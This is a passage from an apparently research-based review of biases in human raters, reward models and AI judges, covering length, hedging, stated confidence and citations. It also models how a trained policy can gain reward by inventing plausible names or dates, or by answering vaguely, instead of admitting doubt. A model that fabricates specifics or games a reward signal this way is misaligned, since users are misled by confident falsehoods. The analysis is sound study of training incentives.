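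The order of the scores matches the human choices, but the gaps between them are far larger than any in the data that trained the model. This may be partly because the replies were unfinished sentences such as "I think it's", with no capital city named, and so hardly resembled the answers that raters compare. The probe is evidence that this model reacts to hedging words, but it doesn't show how much a hedge would lower a complete answer's score.

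### Longer answers

The effect of length is easier to test than the effect of hedging, because every answer has a length and most pairs differ in it. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar regression to votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena (now Arena). The regression included a score for each model's overall strength and terms for differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases. The researchers divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers, so 20 extra tokens (words or pieces of words) count for more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

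Length had a weight of 0.249, while none of the formatting features exceeded 0.031. If the researchers scaled the features in the usual way, so that one unit is a standard deviation, an answer with a one-unit lead in length would beat one from an equally strong model about 56 per cent of the time. Adjusting for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place on the leaderboard, Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

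The regression had no term for correctness. It used the model's overall strength as a proxy, but that is an average, and a particular long answer may be better than the model's usual answers. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate. Arena later added the emotional tone of answers to the analysis and described those results as observational too.

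A regression can also predict which answer would win if both had the same length, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) uses this method to correct the verdicts of AI judges. But the prediction is only reliable if the data contain enough short good answers and long bad ones, and sometimes there are almost none.

In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to carry out 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, which they called excellent, good and intermediate. Practising lawyers who compared the results preferred the higher-level output 66.9 per cent of the time, but that output was also longer in 99.3 per cent of the comparisons. No regression could therefore reliably separate the effect of quality from the effect of length.

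The researchers therefore reversed the difference in length. They kept each excellent output and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. For instance, if the excellent output had 2,000 words and the weaker one 1,400, the new version would have about 2,600. Twelve of the lawyers, who had already judged the original pairs, then compared 300 of the altered ones.

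| Comparison | Excellent output chosen, original pair | Excellent output chosen, weaker output lengthened |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 pairs | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Making the weaker output longer was enough to turn a clear preference against it into a slight preference for it. Yang and colleagues estimate that length accounts for about 66 per cent of the excellent outputs' original lead, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 44 to 94 per cent. Their estimate assumes that being longer helps an output as much as being shorter hurts it, and that rewriting changed only length.

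The second assumption is doubtful. A model asked for another 1,200 words may add useful legal analysis, so some of the lawyers' change of mind could be justified. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't separate a bias towards length from a preference for better content. But two other results make it plausible that the lawyers took shortcuts. They didn't prefer the longer output significantly more often when the difference in length was larger, as if they had noticed which output was longer but not by how much. They also spent a median of only 1.9 minutes per comparison, although half the pairs differed by about 600 words or more, which suggests that they skimmed.

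### Clinicians' choices

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed a medical dataset of 26,804 choices by at least 736 clinicians, who compared answers from 13 models without knowing which model had written them. The clinicians also scored answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, so their choices can be compared with their own accuracy ratings. The answers they chose were longer on the whole.

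Elhassan and colleagues tried to predict the clinicians' choices in 5,168 comparisons with complete data, using different groups of features. They measured fit with pseudo-R², where 0 means the features don't help. Pseudo-R² was 0.551 for accuracy and harmlessness together, 0.588 for length, clarity and completeness together, and 0.731 for all the features together. They conclude that surface features explain slightly more of the choices than safety does.

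That reading seems too strong. The surface features and the safety scores overlap heavily, because clearer and more complete answers also tended to score better for accuracy and harmlessness. Adding the surface features to the safety scores raises the fit by 0.180, and adding the safety scores to the surface features raises it by 0.143, so neither group clearly dominates. Completeness is also hard to dismiss as a surface feature in medicine, because leaving out a dangerous drug interaction makes an answer worse.

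The clinicians rarely contradicted their own ratings. They chose an answer they had scored as less accurate in 2.1 per cent of comparisons, and one they had scored as less harmless in 4.0 per cent. Elhassan and colleagues put more emphasis on the 39 per cent of choices in which the chosen answer was no more accurate than the rejected one. But most of these were ties, so accuracy could not have determined the choice.

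One criterion was how well the answer managed uncertainty. The clinicians preferred the answer that scored higher on this criterion in about 55 per cent of comparisons, and the one that scored lower in only 4.0 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of doubt among experts. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because each clinician supplied both the scores and the choice, and a good overall impression could have raised all the scores at once. The ratings also can't reveal errors that the clinicians missed.

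### Citations as a sign of support

Citations can make an answer look well supported even to a reader who never opens them. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes from people who asked their own questions and compared answers from models, nearly all of which could search the web. Using a method similar to LMSYS's, they found a weight of 0.334 for length and 0.209 for the number of citations. The weight for length was only 0.156 on simple factual questions, so length may matter less for the library question than for a request for advice or analysis.

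The researchers then used a language model to check, in about 800 conversations, whether the cited pages supported the claims attached to them. Citations that supported their claims had a weight of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a weight of 0.27. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect. Some of the irrelevant citations led to loosely related pages, and for others the answering model had made up a connection between the page and the claim.

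On these figures, an irrelevant citation seems to help an answer almost as much as a supporting one. The most likely explanation is that voters saw the links but didn't follow them, although the votes don't show whether anyone did. Miroyan and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Answers that make more claims will often have more citations of every kind, so the weights may partly reflect how much an answer covered. Still, if voters had checked the links, irrelevant citations should have helped much less than supporting ones.

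Anyone collecting preference data therefore needs to check citations as carefully as names and dates. If answer S added a reference to a history of Ellerby Cross that never mentions the library, it would look better supported but be no more accurate.

### When detail deserves to win

One objection is that people are right to like detail, because they ask questions to get information and a longer answer often contains more of it. Hu et al. (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found in controlled experiments that length affects AI judges through the amount of information in the answer. If the same is true of people, adjusting ratings to remove the whole effect of length will also remove some credit that the answer had earned.

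Another of Miroyan and colleagues' experiments supports the objection. They compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search on a general chat site, with citations hidden. Users preferred the version with search for factual questions, which the researchers attribute to the precise figures, dates and names it typically gave. Those details came from web pages, so they were probably right more often than details recalled from memory, and preferring them was reasonable. But an invented name looks the same as one from a web page, so a user who has learned that specific answers are usually good will also trust an answer containing an invented name such as Arthur James Whitlock.

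People can prefer a precise estimate even when they know it is wrong. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) told people the true value of a quantity and asked which of two estimated ranges was better. People often preferred a narrow range that just missed the truth to a wide one that contained it. Similarly, a rater who knew that a library opened in 1926 might prefer "14 May 1923" to "some time in the 1920s", because it is only three years out and much more informative. This is a reasonable way to judge an estimate, but not a model that invented the day and month.

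*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that people generally overestimated the accuracy of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. The study measured trust, though, and a rater could find a long explanation convincing but still prefer a short one.

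The designs differ in how well they answer the objection.

| Design | What it allows for | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Count hedges or words in chosen and rejected answers | Chance, if there are enough pairs | Hedged answers are wrong more often, or longer ones contain more |
| Regression with a strength score for each model | Some models being better overall | The longer answer was better than that model's average |
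| Regression with checked correctness | Most differences in accuracy | One answer was more complete or useful, or the checkers made mistakes |
| Rewrite the weaker answer to make it longer | The original link between length and quality | The rewriting added useful content |
| Change only the hedge or the added words | Differences in the rest of the answer | The edit sounds unnatural |

Editing single answers is therefore the clearest test of bias, but the tester has to choose the edits carefully. To test hedging, the tester can add "I think" to copies of a true sentence, "Edith Marlowe designed it", and a false one, "Arthur James Whitlock designed it". Raters choose between the hedged and plain copies of the same sentence. If they can check the facts and value calibration, they should prefer the plain copy when the name is right and the hedged copy when it is wrong. If they prefer the plain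 copy by the same margin for both sentences, they are responding to tone, and a reward model trained on those choices would learn to favour dropping "I think" whether or not the name is right.

To test whether raters favour length, the tester can add about 20 words to answer T in three ways: repeating what it already says, giving another true detail about the library, or inventing one. If raters prefer the repetitive version to the original, they are rewarding length itself. If they prefer the version with the true detail to the repetitive one, they are rewarding information, as they should. The comparison between the true and invented details matters most for training, because if raters choose the invented one about half the time, a model can get as much reward for making up a detail as for giving a true one.

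## Testing a reward model with matched answers

Edited copies of one answer can test either a group of raters or a reward model. Testing a reward model is much faster, because it can score thousands of copies in the time a person needs for a few. The tester keeps the content fixed, changes only the hedge, the stated confidence or the length, and compares the two scores. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' earlier probe, a matched test uses complete answers, which are closer to what a reward model scores in training.

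### The right order for four answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, take a correct answer and a wrong one, make a hedged copy of each, and set out how a reward model should order the four scores:

$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

For the library question, the order from highest to lowest would be:

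1. "Edith Marlowe designed it."
2. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think Edith Marlowe designed it."
3. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think Arthur James Whitlock designed it."
4. "Arthur James Whitlock designed it."

As with raters, a hedge should lower the score of an answer with the right name and raise the score of one with the wrong name, but it should never matter more than whether the name is right. The worst failure for training is to score the plain Whitlock answer above the hedged Marlowe answer, because the policy would then get more reward for being confidently wrong than for giving a correct answer with a hedge.

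A reward model that can't distinguish the library's designer from the other name can't produce this order. The hedge would lower both scores or raise both, so either the top or the bottom of the order would be wrong. Fein and colleagues therefore expect the order only from a reward model capable of the task, so the test can't be used on questions like the one about Ellerby Cross, even though invented names are most likely to go unnoticed there.

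### Five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested five open reward models: three from Skywork, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from OpenAssistant built on the language model DeBERTa. They used multiple-choice questions from four collections: school mathematics (GSM8K-MC), academic subjects (MMLU), mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench), and questions with especially plausible wrong answers (PlausibleQA). They compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". The two middle columns below are averages over the four collections.

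| Reward model | Hedged wrong answer beat plain wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beat plain wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 34% | 40% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% | 28% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% | 53% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% | 52% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% | 46% | 27.1 points |

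On average, all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. The only exception among the individual results was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 62.6 per cent of the time.

Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, although Fein and colleagues write this as "22.6%" in their main text. A reward model that had picked the correct answer 75 times in 100 would now pick it about 52 times, whereas a relative drop of 22.6% would leave it at about 58.

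A hedged correct answer loses to a plain wrong one when the hedge lowers its score by more than correctness raises it. This loss therefore means that for roughly 23 questions in 100, the reward model had scored the correct answer higher, but by less than the penalty for adding "I'm not entirely sure". Skywork-Llama-8B lost 27 points, even though it led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a standard test of whether reward models rank the better answer first, with 89.4 per cent accuracy. A developer who chose it for that result would have had no warning of the problem.

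The penalty also varied with the subject. Averaged over the five models, hedged wrong answers beat plain ones 8 per cent of the time in mathematics and 26 per cent on PlausibleQA, so the overall figures may exaggerate the penalty for questions like the one about the library. On PlausibleQA, AllenAI-Llama-8B's preference for plain answers depended partly on its knowledge. It preferred the correct answer without a hedge 84.6 per cent of the time when it had ranked that answer above the wrong one, but only 23.5 per cent of the time when it had ranked the wrong one higher. In mathematics it preferred the plain version over 99 per cent of the time in both cases.

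All these results come from one stock hedge, and a tester should try several. Zhou and colleagues' participants relied on "I believe it's" far more often than on "I'm not sure, maybe it's", and reward models may draw similar distinctions. The stock hedge also adds seven words, and the added length alone could affect the score. A control such as "To answer the question you asked, the answer is X" would show how much of the penalty comes from the extra words.

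The test also does not cover the choice between answers S and H from the library example. Unlike a hedged copy of S, which still names Whitlock, H names nobody. If a reward model scores H lower than S, the cause may be the expressed doubt, the missing name, or both.

### When marking down a hedge is reasonable

When a reward model can't check a fact, a hedge may be useful evidence that the answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0 per cent of the time and their unhedged ones 40.2 per cent. Under the calculation used for Zhou and colleagues' exam questions, a judge who cared only about correctness would choose an unhedged answer over a hedged one about 62 per cent of the time, a Bradley-Terry lead of about 0.5.

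A reward model that had learned exactly this lead would score the plain copy higher in every matched pair. Win rates near 100 per cent are therefore consistent with a mild and justified penalty, because they show which copy scored higher but not by how much.

The loss of accuracy is harder to explain. A penalty of 0.5 should reverse only close decisions, and on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Qwen-8B scored the better answer 10.68 higher on average. A penalty this small would not have lowered its accuracy by 23 points unless its leads were much smaller for short multiple-choice answers.

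Some developers penalise hedges on purpose. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a reward for image captions that is reduced for excessive hedging, because a model could otherwise raise its reward by hedging everything. The method allows more hedges in longer captions. Each hedge over the limit cuts the remaining reward by about 10 per cent, so five extra hedges cut it by about 39 per cent in total. The method doesn't penalise occasional hedges, unlike a reward model that lowers the score for a single "I'm not entirely sure".

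### Stated confidence

A model can also express doubt with a number. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took the pairs of chosen and rejected answers in the original RewardBench. They added an instruction explaining a confidence scale from 0 to 10, then appended a random score to each answer, from 7 to 10 for high confidence or 0 to 3 for low. The table gives the results for three models as percentages of the preferences counted.

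| Comparison | ArmoRM | Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | Tulu-2-DPO-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer beat rejected answer, no confidence stated | 92% | 83% | 75% |
| Chosen answer: high confidence beat low | 97% | 97% | 60% |
| Rejected answer: high confidence beat low | 87% | 94% | 59% |
| Chosen answer with low confidence beat rejected answer with high | 41% | 48% | 64% |

A reward model that encouraged calibration would favour high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. ArmoRM and Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture strongly favoured high confidence on both. When the confidence scores contradicted the quality of the answers, ArmoRM's accuracy fell from 92 to 41 per cent, worse than guessing. Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy trained by direct preference optimisation and used here as a reward model, was steadier, but it still favoured high confidence almost equally for chosen and rejected answers.

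These reward models had probably been trained on few answers that ended in a confidence score. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack them. A high confidence score may simply resemble a good grade for the answer. RewardBench also includes chat and safety questions, where a rejected answer is not necessarily false.

Fein and colleagues replaced the numbers with "low", "medium" and "high" after finding that some reward models favoured particular numbers. They measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred on a correct answer and whether it had ranked that answer first. A reward model that preferred "high" only when it had ranked the correct answer first would have a strong correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.001 for DeBERTa, so even the best model was only loosely calibrated. Both teams later used their findings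 to correct the reward.

### Longer answers to the same question

Fein and colleagues found that newer reward models can be biased against longer answers, the opposite of the usual complaint. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one (184 words) for each problem in a set of school mathematics problems. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be more verbose, averaging 477 words. If length made no difference, a reward model would choose the correct solution over the wrong one as often when it was verbose as when it was in its original form.

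| Reward model | Concise correct solution chosen | Verbose correct solution chosen |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa could not distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were about the same length. It probably appeared to succeed with the verbose solutions because it was choosing the longer text. If so, it would choose a verbose wrong solution just as readily.

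The other four chose the wrong solution more often when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. The rewriting may also partly explain the result, because a small model that stretches a solution to nearly three times its length can introduce mistakes or muddle the explanation. A reward model should score such flawed solutions lower.

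The newer models still tend to score longer answers higher on more varied material. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between score and length was 0.61 for DeBERTa and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the others. But these figures combine answers to different prompts, and the longer answers may also have been better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each prompt in another set, the average absolute correlation was only 0.10. Since a policy earns more reward by giving a different answer to the same prompt, the smaller figure is a better guide to how much it could gain from writing more.

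In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues tested four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset and still found a preference for length. To make each pair of answers, they had GPT-4o lengthen an answer and then shorten the result, and they used the two rewrites as the pair. They also asked people to judge the same pairs. Because GPT-4o had rewritten both answers, its style was less likely to favour one of them. The precaution seems worthwhile, because Fein and colleagues found that every reward model they tested gave higher or lower scores to text resembling the writing of particular language models.

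The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1 per cent of pairs, compared with 33.7 per cent for people. They preferred the version with more technical jargon in 47.5 per cent, and people did in 20.9 per cent. The human figures are based on about 90 pairs each, so they have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points, but both differences are more than 26 points.

People's dislike of jargon in these pairs seems to contradict the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers in that data contained jargon, human raters chose the one with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time, probably because jargon in ordinary answers often comes with expertise. People no longer favoured jargon once Bharadwaj and colleagues had separated it from expertise. The reward models had already learned to give jargon some credit, so a reward model can acquire a preference from raters who don't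 hold it.

### AI judges and length

Hu et al. used GPT-4 to compare its own ordinary answers with versions written under different instructions. It preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary answers to concise ones. Length alone evidently did not determine its preferences, since an answer pasted three times in a row lost to a single copy, as did an answer padded with broad, unrelated details. When the researchers told the answering model to be detailed, relevant and logical, its win rate against its ordinary answers rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

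The researchers measured information by conditional entropy, roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. By that measure, an invented middle name can add as much information as a real one. They tested biased, illogical and contradictory answers, among others, but not answers with plausible false details. Their results therefore explain why a judge might favour answer S over a shorter one, but don't show whether it would detect that Whitlock was invented.

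Weaker judges favor padding that adds nothing more than stronger judges do. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured verbosity bias by adding the same innocuous text to answers. It reports a bias of 0.547 for the small model Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

### AI judges and hedges

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether AI judges could ignore hedges when given the correct answer. The researchers took answers that people had already marked right or wrong and made copies with a hedge, with a strengthener and with neither. Each judge received the question, a reference answer and one of the copies, and decided whether the copy was correct. The table shows how often five judges accepted correct answers from GPT-4.

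| Judge | Plain | With strengthener | With hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

All the judges except GPT-4-turbo accepted plain answers most often and hedged ones least often, the same order that Zhou and colleagues found in their reward model. Larger models were generally less affected, but GPT-4o still rejected about a fifth of the correct answers it had previously accepted when a hedge was added.

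Nine people did the same task with a sample of 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3 per cent for plain answers and 87.0 per cent for hedged ones. This is compatible with the signs in preference datasets that people dislike hedges, because these participants only had to match an answer against a reference, not say which of two answers they liked better. The result suggests that people can disregard a hedge once they know the correct answer, which AI judges don't always do when given the same information.

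When the judges compared pairs without a reference answer, hedging the correct answer reduced GPT-4o's accuracy from 93.3 to 88.3 per cent and Llama-3-8B's from 77.0 to 46.8 per cent. In a further comparison, Llama-3-70B preferred a stronger GPT model's answers to a weaker one's 58.6 per cent of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, that figure fell to 22.8 per cent, so a developer relying on this judge would have concluded that the weaker model was much better.

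These judges date from 2024 or earlier, but more recent evidence suggests the problem persists. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that making one answer more assertive shifted the probability of a verdict by about 4 to 11 percentage points under an ordinary judging method. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases, including length and assertiveness, and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Skywork-Llama-8B remained highly susceptible to several.

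*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a test in which the wrong answer begins with a phrase such as "It is definitively established that" and the correct one with "It is possible that". This is a demanding test, but if a judge chooses the wrong answer, the tester can't tell whether it rewarded the certainty or penalised the doubt. Adding the phrase to only one answer at a time would separate these effects.

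### Vague answers without hedges

Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that reward models preferred vague answers in about 61 per cent of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. At first sight, this seems inconsistent with a preference for unhedged or specific answers.

But Bharadwaj and colleagues use "vagueness" to mean making many broad claims instead of a few concrete ones, and such claims can sound entirely confident. One of their examples is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being." A vague answer to the library question might be "The Ellerby Cross library reflects the civic ambitions, architectural tastes and educational ideals of its time." This answer contains no hedging and gives a rater almost nothing to check. The researchers suggest that raters may penalise vague statements less because such statements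 are harder to disprove. By answering vaguely, a model that doesn't know the architect could therefore avoid both the risk of naming the wrong person and the penalty for saying "I'm not sure".

GPT-4o wrote the vague versions to touch on a wider range of topics, so a reward model may have scored them higher for their breadth rather than their lack of detail. All 100 questions were about research on language processing, and three of the authors supplied the human judgements because the subject needed expertise. The study didn't test an honest but less precise claim, such as "It opened in the 1920s" in place of "It opened on 14 May 1923".

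### From a score gap to a change in behaviour

A gap of 1 between two scores can be large for one reward model and negligible for another. On RewardBench 2, AllenAI-Llama-8B scored the better answer 2.81 higher on average, about a quarter of the gap for Skywork-Qwen-8B. A tester should therefore report the drop in score from a hedge as a share of the same reward model's increase for a correct answer. If naming Marlowe instead of Whitlock raises the score by 2, and adding "I'm not entirely sure" lowers it by 1.5, the hedge cancels three-quarters of the increase from the correct name.

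Even a large penalty may not change the policy much if β is high or the starting policy almost never hedges. Fein and colleagues did not train a policy with their five reward models, and they caution that the starting model, the training algorithm and the method of sampling answers may affect which biases a policy learns.

A policy could also respond to the same penalty by dropping "I'm not entirely sure" and keeping Whitlock's name, or by dropping the name as well and writing something vague. Which response gets more reward depends on how often the invented name is right and how much the reward model deducts when it is wrong.

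## When invented detail earns more reward than a hedge

A developer can estimate whether inventing a name earns a policy more reward than admitting doubt by calculating how often answer S would beat answer H. Whitlock is the wrong name, but raters judge many questions of this kind, and on some of them the model's guess will be right. Let

- q be the chance that the specific in S is true,
- d be the detection rate, the chance that a rater notices when it is false,
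- a be the share of comparisons that S wins when the rater notices no error, and
- b be the share that S wins when the rater notices one.

A rater can notice an error only if the specific is false, so this happens in a share (1 − q)d of comparisons. S wins b of those and a of the rest, which gives

$$P(S \text{ wins}) = a - (a - b)(1 - q)d$$

Suppose that 30 per cent of such guesses are right and that raters catch 20 per cent of the false ones, which is close to the upper limit of 21 per cent for ordinary answers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that S wins 75 per cent of the time when the rater notices no error and 10 per cent when the rater notices one. Raters then notice an error in 14 per cent of comparisons (0.7 × 0.2), and S wins 65.9 per cent of the time.

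Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this win rate corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.66. With β at 0.1, an exactly optimal policy's odds of writing S rather than H would be roughly 700 times what they were before training. If it wrote H ten times as often as S before training, it would write S about 70 times as often as H afterwards. Even if the guesses are never right (q = 0), S still wins 62 per cent of the time.

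### How many errors raters have to catch

S stops paying when its win rate falls to one half, which happens at a detection rate of

$$d^* = \frac{a - 0.5}{(a - b)(1 - q)}$$

The table gives this threshold for several values of a and q, with b kept at 10 per cent.

| S wins when no error is noticed (a) | Guesses never right | Right 30% of the time | Right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 11% | 16% | 28% |
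| 65% | 27% | 39% | 68% |
| 75% | 38% | 55% | 96% |
| 85% | 47% | 67% | Not possible |

The threshold is very sensitive to a. In the preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues searched, unhedged answers won only about 53 to 55 per cent of comparisons with hedged ones. If S had only that advantage, and guesses were right 30 per cent of the time, catching 20 per cent of errors would be enough to stop S from earning more reward than H. S's advantage is probably larger, because H also fails to name an architect and S gives an exact date. A developer can measure a by comparing H with specific answers known to be true, so that raters have no error to notice. They can measure b by telling raters about the error before they choose.

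The threshold also depends on b, which needn't be low. Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as a judge and found that it sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one, even when it had detected the errors. If S won 30 per cent of the comparisons in which raters noticed the error, the threshold in the main example would rise from 55 to 79 per cent.

### Should a guess that is probably right lose?

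When guesses are right 60 per cent of the time, raters in the main example would have to catch 96 per cent of the false ones to stop S from earning more reward than a hedge. Above about 62 per cent, S would earn more even if raters caught every false guess. But it isn't obvious that S should earn less in these cases, since someone who asks for an architect's name may well prefer a 60 per cent chance of getting the right one to no name at all.

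*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scoring rule that makes this trade-off explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A threshold of 60 per cent corresponds to a penalty of 1.5, so a guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right is worth making if a wrong name does less than 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good. That may be true of a casual question about a library but is unlikely to be true of a drug dose. H should also score above zero because it gets the decade right, so S needs a higher chance of being right to be the better answer.

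Even when the guess is worth making, S doesn't show how uncertain it is. "Probably Arthur James Whitlock, though I'm not certain" would give the reader the same name and a fair idea of how far to trust it, and it should beat both S and H. Raters who see only S and H can't choose this answer, so a developer who wants calibrated guesses has to include them in the comparisons.

### How exam marking also favours guessing

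Kalai and colleagues proposed their rule because most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". They prove that abstaining is never the best response under this marking, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, on which a language model scores answers from 1 to 10. Judging by its rubric, "I don't know" may still score lower there than a fair answer containing false claims.

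OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No specific answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting as little as 0.05 of a point for each wrong answer would reverse the order.

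Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of scoring in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning on quiz and exam questions, with a reward of 2 for a correct answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. The model guessed more as questions became less familiar. When abstaining earned 0 instead, it abstained more as questions became less familiar.

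Like exam marking, preference training can reward an uncertain model more for guessing than for admitting doubt. But an exam marker has the answer key, so a wrong guess earns no more than "I don't know". A rater who misses the error can prefer the wrong guess, which is why S won 62 per cent of the time in the example even when its guesses were never right. Raters who notice an error can also rank the guess below the hedge, which right-or-wrong marking never does. If they noticed every error, the raters in the main example would favour S only when its guesses were right more than 62 per cent of the time, as if they were marking by Kalai and colleagues' rule with a penalty of 1.6.

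The two pressures can also act on the same model. Even a developer with perfect preference labels might choose between versions of a model by benchmark accuracy, and so pick the one that guesses more.

### The gap implied by published ratings

The detection rate is unnecessary if someone has already measured how often the false answer wins. Multiplying the difference between two Elo ratings, such as Wu and Aji's, by ln(10)/400 (about 0.0058) gives the gap in reward.

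Among the crowd, long answers with several major errors had a 58 per cent win rate over short correct ones, which corresponds to a reward gap of +0.32. The experts' ratings imply a win rate of 31 per cent and a gap of −0.79. With β at 0.1, optimal training on the crowd's choices would multiply the odds of the long, false answer by about 24, while training on the experts' choices would divide them by about 2,700.

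The contrast between crowd and experts depends on the errors being major. The table shows the same conversion for each kind of error and adds Wu and Aji's two AI judges. Each entry gives the reward gap favouring the long answer with errors over the short correct one, then the long answer's win rate.

| Errors in the long answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One minor | +0.60 (65%) | +0.62 (65%) | +1.84 (86%) | +1.23 (77%) |
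| Several minor | +0.36 (59%) | −0.03 (49%) | +0.63 (65%) | +0.75 (68%) |
| Several major | +0.32 (58%) | −0.79 (31%) | −1.35 (21%) | −0.42 (40%) |

In the first row, the closest to the library question, the experts favoured the false answer as strongly as the crowd did, and the AI judges favoured it even more. Replacing crowd workers with skilled readers of English, such as Wu and Aji's experts, would therefore do little to reduce the preference for an answer like S.

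These gaps are rough. The table shows what extra detail can earn despite an error, but not what S would earn against H, because the short correct answers contained no hedges. Some of the extra detail in the long answers was also true and useful. The expert ratings rested on few comparisons, each of which moved a rating by at most 32 points, so they may not have spread out fully, and the table may understate the experts' preferences.

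### What the reward model can't see

The reward model also introduces its own error, which the calculation so far has left out by assuming that the model reproduces the raters' choices exactly. The error arises because the model has only the text to go on. If it has no information about either building, it can't distinguish "Arthur James Whitlock designed the library" from a true sentence about another town's architect, so it has to give them similar scores.

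In the main example, raters prefer a true specific to the hedge 75 per cent of the time, a reward gap of 1.10, and a false one 62 per cent of the time, a gap of 0.49. A reward model that can't distinguish them fits the labels best by scoring both 0.66 above the hedge, which loses the distinction produced by the raters' limited fact-checking. A reward model with accurate information about every architect in the country would preserve that distinction, but it would still score the false specific 0.49 above the hedge because it is trained on the raters' choices.

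The reward model can also average across subjects. Suppose 90 per cent of the specifics in the preference data are true because most questions are about well-known things. S-like answers then win 73.7 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.03. If the reward model can't distinguish obscure subjects from well-known ones, the answer that invents an architect for Ellerby Cross gets the same 1.03 advantage, which comes from true answers to easier questions.

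Kang and colleagues found evidence of this kind of averaging. They trained reward models to predict whether answers were correct and varied only the labels on unfamiliar examples, which required knowledge the underlying language model lacked. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct answers, the reward model increasingly gave high scores to unfamiliar test answers, including false ones, and when they were all false, it increasingly gave low scores, including to true ones.

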